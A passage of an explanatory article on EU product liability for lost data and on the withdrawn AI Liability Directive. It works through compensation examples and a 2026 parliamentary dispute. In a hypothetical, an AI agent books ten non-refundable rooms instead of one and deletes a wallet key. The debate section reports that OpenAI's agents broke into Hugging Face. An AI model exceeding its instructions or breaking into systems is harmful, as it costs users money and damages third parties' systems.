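- destruction or corruption of data that have no professional use

Compensation covers all material losses that result from this damage, such as medical bills, lost income or the cost of restoring files. It covers pain and suffering only where national law allows. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, because the directive protects only natural persons.

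Unlike in 1985, a laptop that its owner uses mostly for work qualifies, provided that the owner also uses it privately.

There was some disagreement about psychological harm. In their explanatory statement, Botoş and Arimont accepted that countries might compensate it if a court-ordered medical expert confirmed that it affected the victim's general health. The adopted preamble still requires medical certification and an effect on general health, but a court no longer has to order the expert.

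### How the data clause changed

The Commission's draft covered the "loss or corruption of data" unless the owner used the data exclusively for work. The Commission cited the growing value of intangible assets as its reason and gave the example of content deleted from a hard drive.

Botoş and Arimont wrote in the explanatory statement of a European Parliament report that four data protection laws already dealt appropriately with lost and corrupted data, so they did not "see a need to include this type of harm". Yet the report's binding articles do include it.

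The most likely explanation is that the statement dates from the spring of 2023. The committees considered the co-rapporteurs' draft on 26 April, according to the European Parliament's *ΠΡΑΚΤΙΚΑ* (2023), the Greek minutes of the meeting. Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products* lists 387 amendments from members, dated 4 May. The statement differs from the October text on the standard of proof as well as on data, which suggests that nobody revised it after the negotiations. The October text may also contain a leftover, since its preamble removes data from the Commission's list of losses that countries should compensate in full.

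The committees' clause was narrower than the Commission's. It covered only the "destruction or irreversible corruption" of data not used for work at all, and only losses above 1,000 euros. The adopted law drops the word "irreversible" and the threshold but still excludes data that people also use for work.

Botoş voted for the committee text and praised its legal clarity on data. In December he defended the final deal, which covers data more broadly. In his published remarks, he does not mention the earlier objection or explain why he accepted the change.

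### The price of lost photographs

Suppose a phone maker's faulty update erases a woman's family photographs and she has no other copy. A recovery company charges her 700 euros to bring them back, or 1,400 euros if the job is harder. If she proves the defect and its link with the loss, the four positions produce these results:

| Position | 700-euro bill | 1,400-euro bill | 1,400-euro bill, photographs also used for work |
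|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft | 700 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Co-rapporteurs' statement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Committee text | 0 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Adopted law | 700 | 1,400 | 0 |

Under the committee text, she would presumably have received the full 1,400 euros, not just the 400 above the threshold, because the clause set 1,000 euros as a threshold for compensation but did not mention deducting it.

The word "irreversible" could have caused another problem. The committees' preamble gave deleted files as an example even if the owner could pay to recover them, so this claim would probably have survived. But if the update had scrambled the photographs instead of deleting them, the phone maker could have argued that the damage was not irreversible because a technician could repair it.

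The committees wanted the threshold to prevent too many lawsuits. That was a reasonable concern, since one update can reach many people. If an update erased the files of 100,000 people and each paid 300 euros for recovery, the total loss would be 30 million euros. The phone maker would have owed nothing under the committee text, but could owe the whole amount under the adopted law. The directive also leaves people free to use collective actions, which make small claims more practical.

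The technology industry group CCIA Europe liked the narrower clause, and its *Revised Product Liability Rules Adopted by European Parliament Committees* (2023) lists it among the improvements to the Commission's draft. But the threshold would have protected a company most when its mistake caused many people a small loss each. It would also have treated data worse than property, since the reform abolished the old 500-euro threshold for property. The woman could have claimed for a 700-euro camera but not for 700 euros' worth of recovered photographs.

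If she can restore the photographs for free from a complete backup, she has no material loss and receives nothing. The same applies if she can download them again or the phone maker restores them. If the backup is a year old, she can still claim the cost of recovering the missing year's photographs.

If she never made a backup, the phone maker may argue that she was partly to blame. The committees' preamble allowed a court to reduce compensation where it was reasonable to expect regular backups in a second location. The adopted preamble omits that example, but the general rule on negligent victims remains. A court that held her half responsible could reduce the 1,400 euros to 700.

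Oddly, she could receive less compensation if nobody can recover the photographs than if someone can. She would have no recovery bill, and family photographs rarely have a market price, so her material loss may be close to zero. Whether she receives anything for the distress depends on national law.

The adopted preamble excludes files with some professional use to avoid too many lawsuits, the same reason the committees gave for their threshold. If a fire in a defective charger destroys a freelance designer's laptop, the designer can claim for the laptop if it was also for private use, but not for any file that served both purposes. If the laptop held 5,000 family photographs and 20 invoices, and one company recovers them all for 1,400 euros, only the photographs qualify, but the directive does not explain how to divide the bill. Dividing it by the number of files would give the designer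 nearly the full amount, though a court might prefer another method.

A manufacturer could object that a program that loses files is unreliable rather than unsafe. The preamble links the test of defectiveness to protecting health and property, without mentioning data. The objection should usually fail, because the clause on data would have little purpose if safety did not include keeping data safe. Courts will still have to decide how much protection against data loss people are entitled to expect, especially from free or experimental software.

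### Whether data protection law was enough

The co-rapporteurs' reason for leaving data out is weaker than it looks, because only one of the four laws they list, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is general. Of the other three, one governs how police and other criminal justice authorities handle personal data, one governs how the EU's own institutions handle it, and one protects privacy in electronic communications.

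The GDPR gives the argument some support. It requires organisations that handle personal data to guard against accidental loss as well as leaks, and lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules. If a badly run cloud storage service loses a customer's photographs, the customer may well have a claim.

The GDPR may not help the woman whose phone was erased. It imposes duties on those who process personal data, not on manufacturers as such, and the phone maker may never have handled the photographs stored on her device. Even where the GDPR applies, she would need to show a breach of data protection rules, whereas under strict liability she needs to show a defect. The GDPR also protects only information about identifiable people, so it would not help someone who lost an unfinished novel or years of progress in a game.

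Data protection law would therefore have left many victims of faulty updates without compensation. The Commission's draft named the same four laws as the co-rapporteurs, but only to preserve people's existing rights under them. The adopted preamble does the same and expressly distinguishes destroyed or corrupted data from leaks and breaches of data protection rules.

The co-rapporteurs' argument is much stronger against a proposal from the other side. Amendments that Parltrack lists under the name of René Repasi, the Socialist negotiator, would have added the theft, unauthorised copying and leakage of data, including when poor cybersecurity let someone in. A thief who copies the photographs leaves the originals in place, so the woman has lost no data, but she may suffer embarrassment or fraud, which is the kind of harm the GDPR was designed for.

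The GDPR may not cover a leak from a product whose maker never handles the data. If a home camera stores recordings only on the owner's network and a weakness in the camera lets a stranger copy them, the owner may have no GDPR claim against the maker. Repasi's amendments would have filled that gap, but neither the committees nor the final negotiators accepted them. Under the adopted law, a leak does not by itself give the owner a claim, although one that caused a medically recognised psychological injury might, since the claim would then be for personal injury.

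### Money lost through an AI agent's mistake

According to the preamble, privacy infringements, discrimination and pure economic loss do not by themselves create liability. Pure economic loss is a loss of money that does not result from an injury, damaged property or lost data.

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to book one hotel room for 400 euros. The agent instead books ten non-refundable rooms, and the traveller loses 3,600 euros. The traveller has no claim under the directive, even if the agent was defective.

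If the agent instead deletes the only key to a private online wallet holding 3,600 euros in cryptocurrency, the traveller seems to have a claim for the full amount, because the loss results from the destruction of data. Both mistakes cost the traveller 3,600 euros and may have the same technical cause, but only the deletion involves a kind of damage on the list.

The limit can be defended because almost any error in a widely used program can cost someone money, and an insurer would find it hard to estimate the total. Personal injury and damaged property set at least some boundary, but drawing the line there leaves out much of the harm that software is most likely to do.

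Repasi's amendments would have included pure economic loss. They would also have let people claim for non-material harm alone, on the ground that digital products are more likely than other products to cause it. For example, biased data in recruitment software could damage an applicant's reputation. The adopted law allows compensation for non-material harm only when it results from a listed type of damage.

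The traveller can still sue the agent's provider under their contract, although the contract may limit the provider's liability. The directive forbids such limits only for claims brought under the directive. Otherwise the traveller must rely on national fault-based law, which requires proof that the provider was careless and may not compensate purely financial losses.

### The AI Liability Directive

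The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed on 28 September 2022 along with the revised product liability directive, was meant to help with fault-based claims of this kind. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption linking fault to the harm an AI system causes. If the traveller had shown that the provider neglected a relevant duty, such as testing the agent properly, the court could have presumed that this neglect led to the ten bookings. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems.

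The proposal would not have introduced strict liability. National law would still have decided whether purely financial losses could be compensated, so the traveller might have received no money even after proving the claim.

Parliament had asked for more in 2020, when it backed a resolution by Axel Voss, a German member of the European People's Party, that called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Voss later became the rapporteur for the AI Liability Directive, but Parliament suspended its discussions until the AI Act was complete. In September 2024 a study by Parliament's research service recommended turning the proposed directive into a broader law on software liability.

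The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. The Commission left open whether it would propose something else. In May 2025 the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, for which Botoş had handled the product liability bill, called the AI proposal premature and unnecessary. The rapporteur, Kosma Złotowski, had earlier tried to exclude standalone software from product liability. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

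Voss and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei opposed the withdrawal and asked the Commission to bring back an updated version, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. In December 2025 the Committee on Legal Affairs rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* records.

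A study that Parliament published in July 2025 took a third view. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the study concluded that neither the revised product liability directive nor the AI Liability Directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI, and that the EU needed a separate strict liability regime for such systems.

### The dispute of October 2026

The argument came up again on 22 October 2026, during a Strasbourg debate on the global governance of AI. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the directive a mistake and asked the Commission to reintroduce it. In the S&D Group's *S&Ds on AI governance*, he linked this demand to recent cyberattacks and argued that large technology companies could not be left to police themselves.

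Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. She said nobody would call the charger innovative, and its manufacturer would have to pay. She wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

The revised directive applies only to products that have been placed on the market or put into service, so it may not cover a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. Even if it did, a company could not claim under the directive if such a model broke into its systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, told Jahangir that several members saw gaps in the protection of both the public and European businesses. Stanciuc notes that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested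 a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. He did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European People's Party, opposed new rules, arguing that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook and that Europe could not shape global rules while its developers fell behind American and Chinese competitors. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that she accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet". But Voss, from the same party, called in that debate for international AI rules that would include liability requirements.

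Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the AI Liability Directive but had met "a big reluctance" among the governments. He added that the AI Act and the revised product liability directive already covered some aspects of liability.

Kokalari, van Sparrentak and Voss all voted with Botoş for the committee text in October 2023. They agreed that software makers should pay for injuries and damaged property without proof of fault. Their later dispute is about what that law does not cover.

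Benifei had already said in an interview that the AI Act's fines punish a company but do not compensate the victim. This is a strong reply to Kokalari's argument about the Act, because a fine on the hotel-booking agent's provider would not return the traveller's 3,600 euros. Her concern about competitiveness is harder to dismiss, because fault-based rules would add legal costs for European developers as well as American ones, although neither side offered figures.

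Van Sparrentak's comparison is less useful as an argument for reviving the AI Liability Directive. If an AI system that goes on sale after the new rules start to apply sets a house on fire because of a defect, its manufacturer will already be strictly liable, as a charger's manufacturer is. For losses the new rules don't cover, the AI Liability Directive would have required proof of fault, which the owner of the charged phone does not need. Treating AI companies like charger makers in those cases would require a new strict liability law, and the governments that resisted the milder proposal would have to agree to it.
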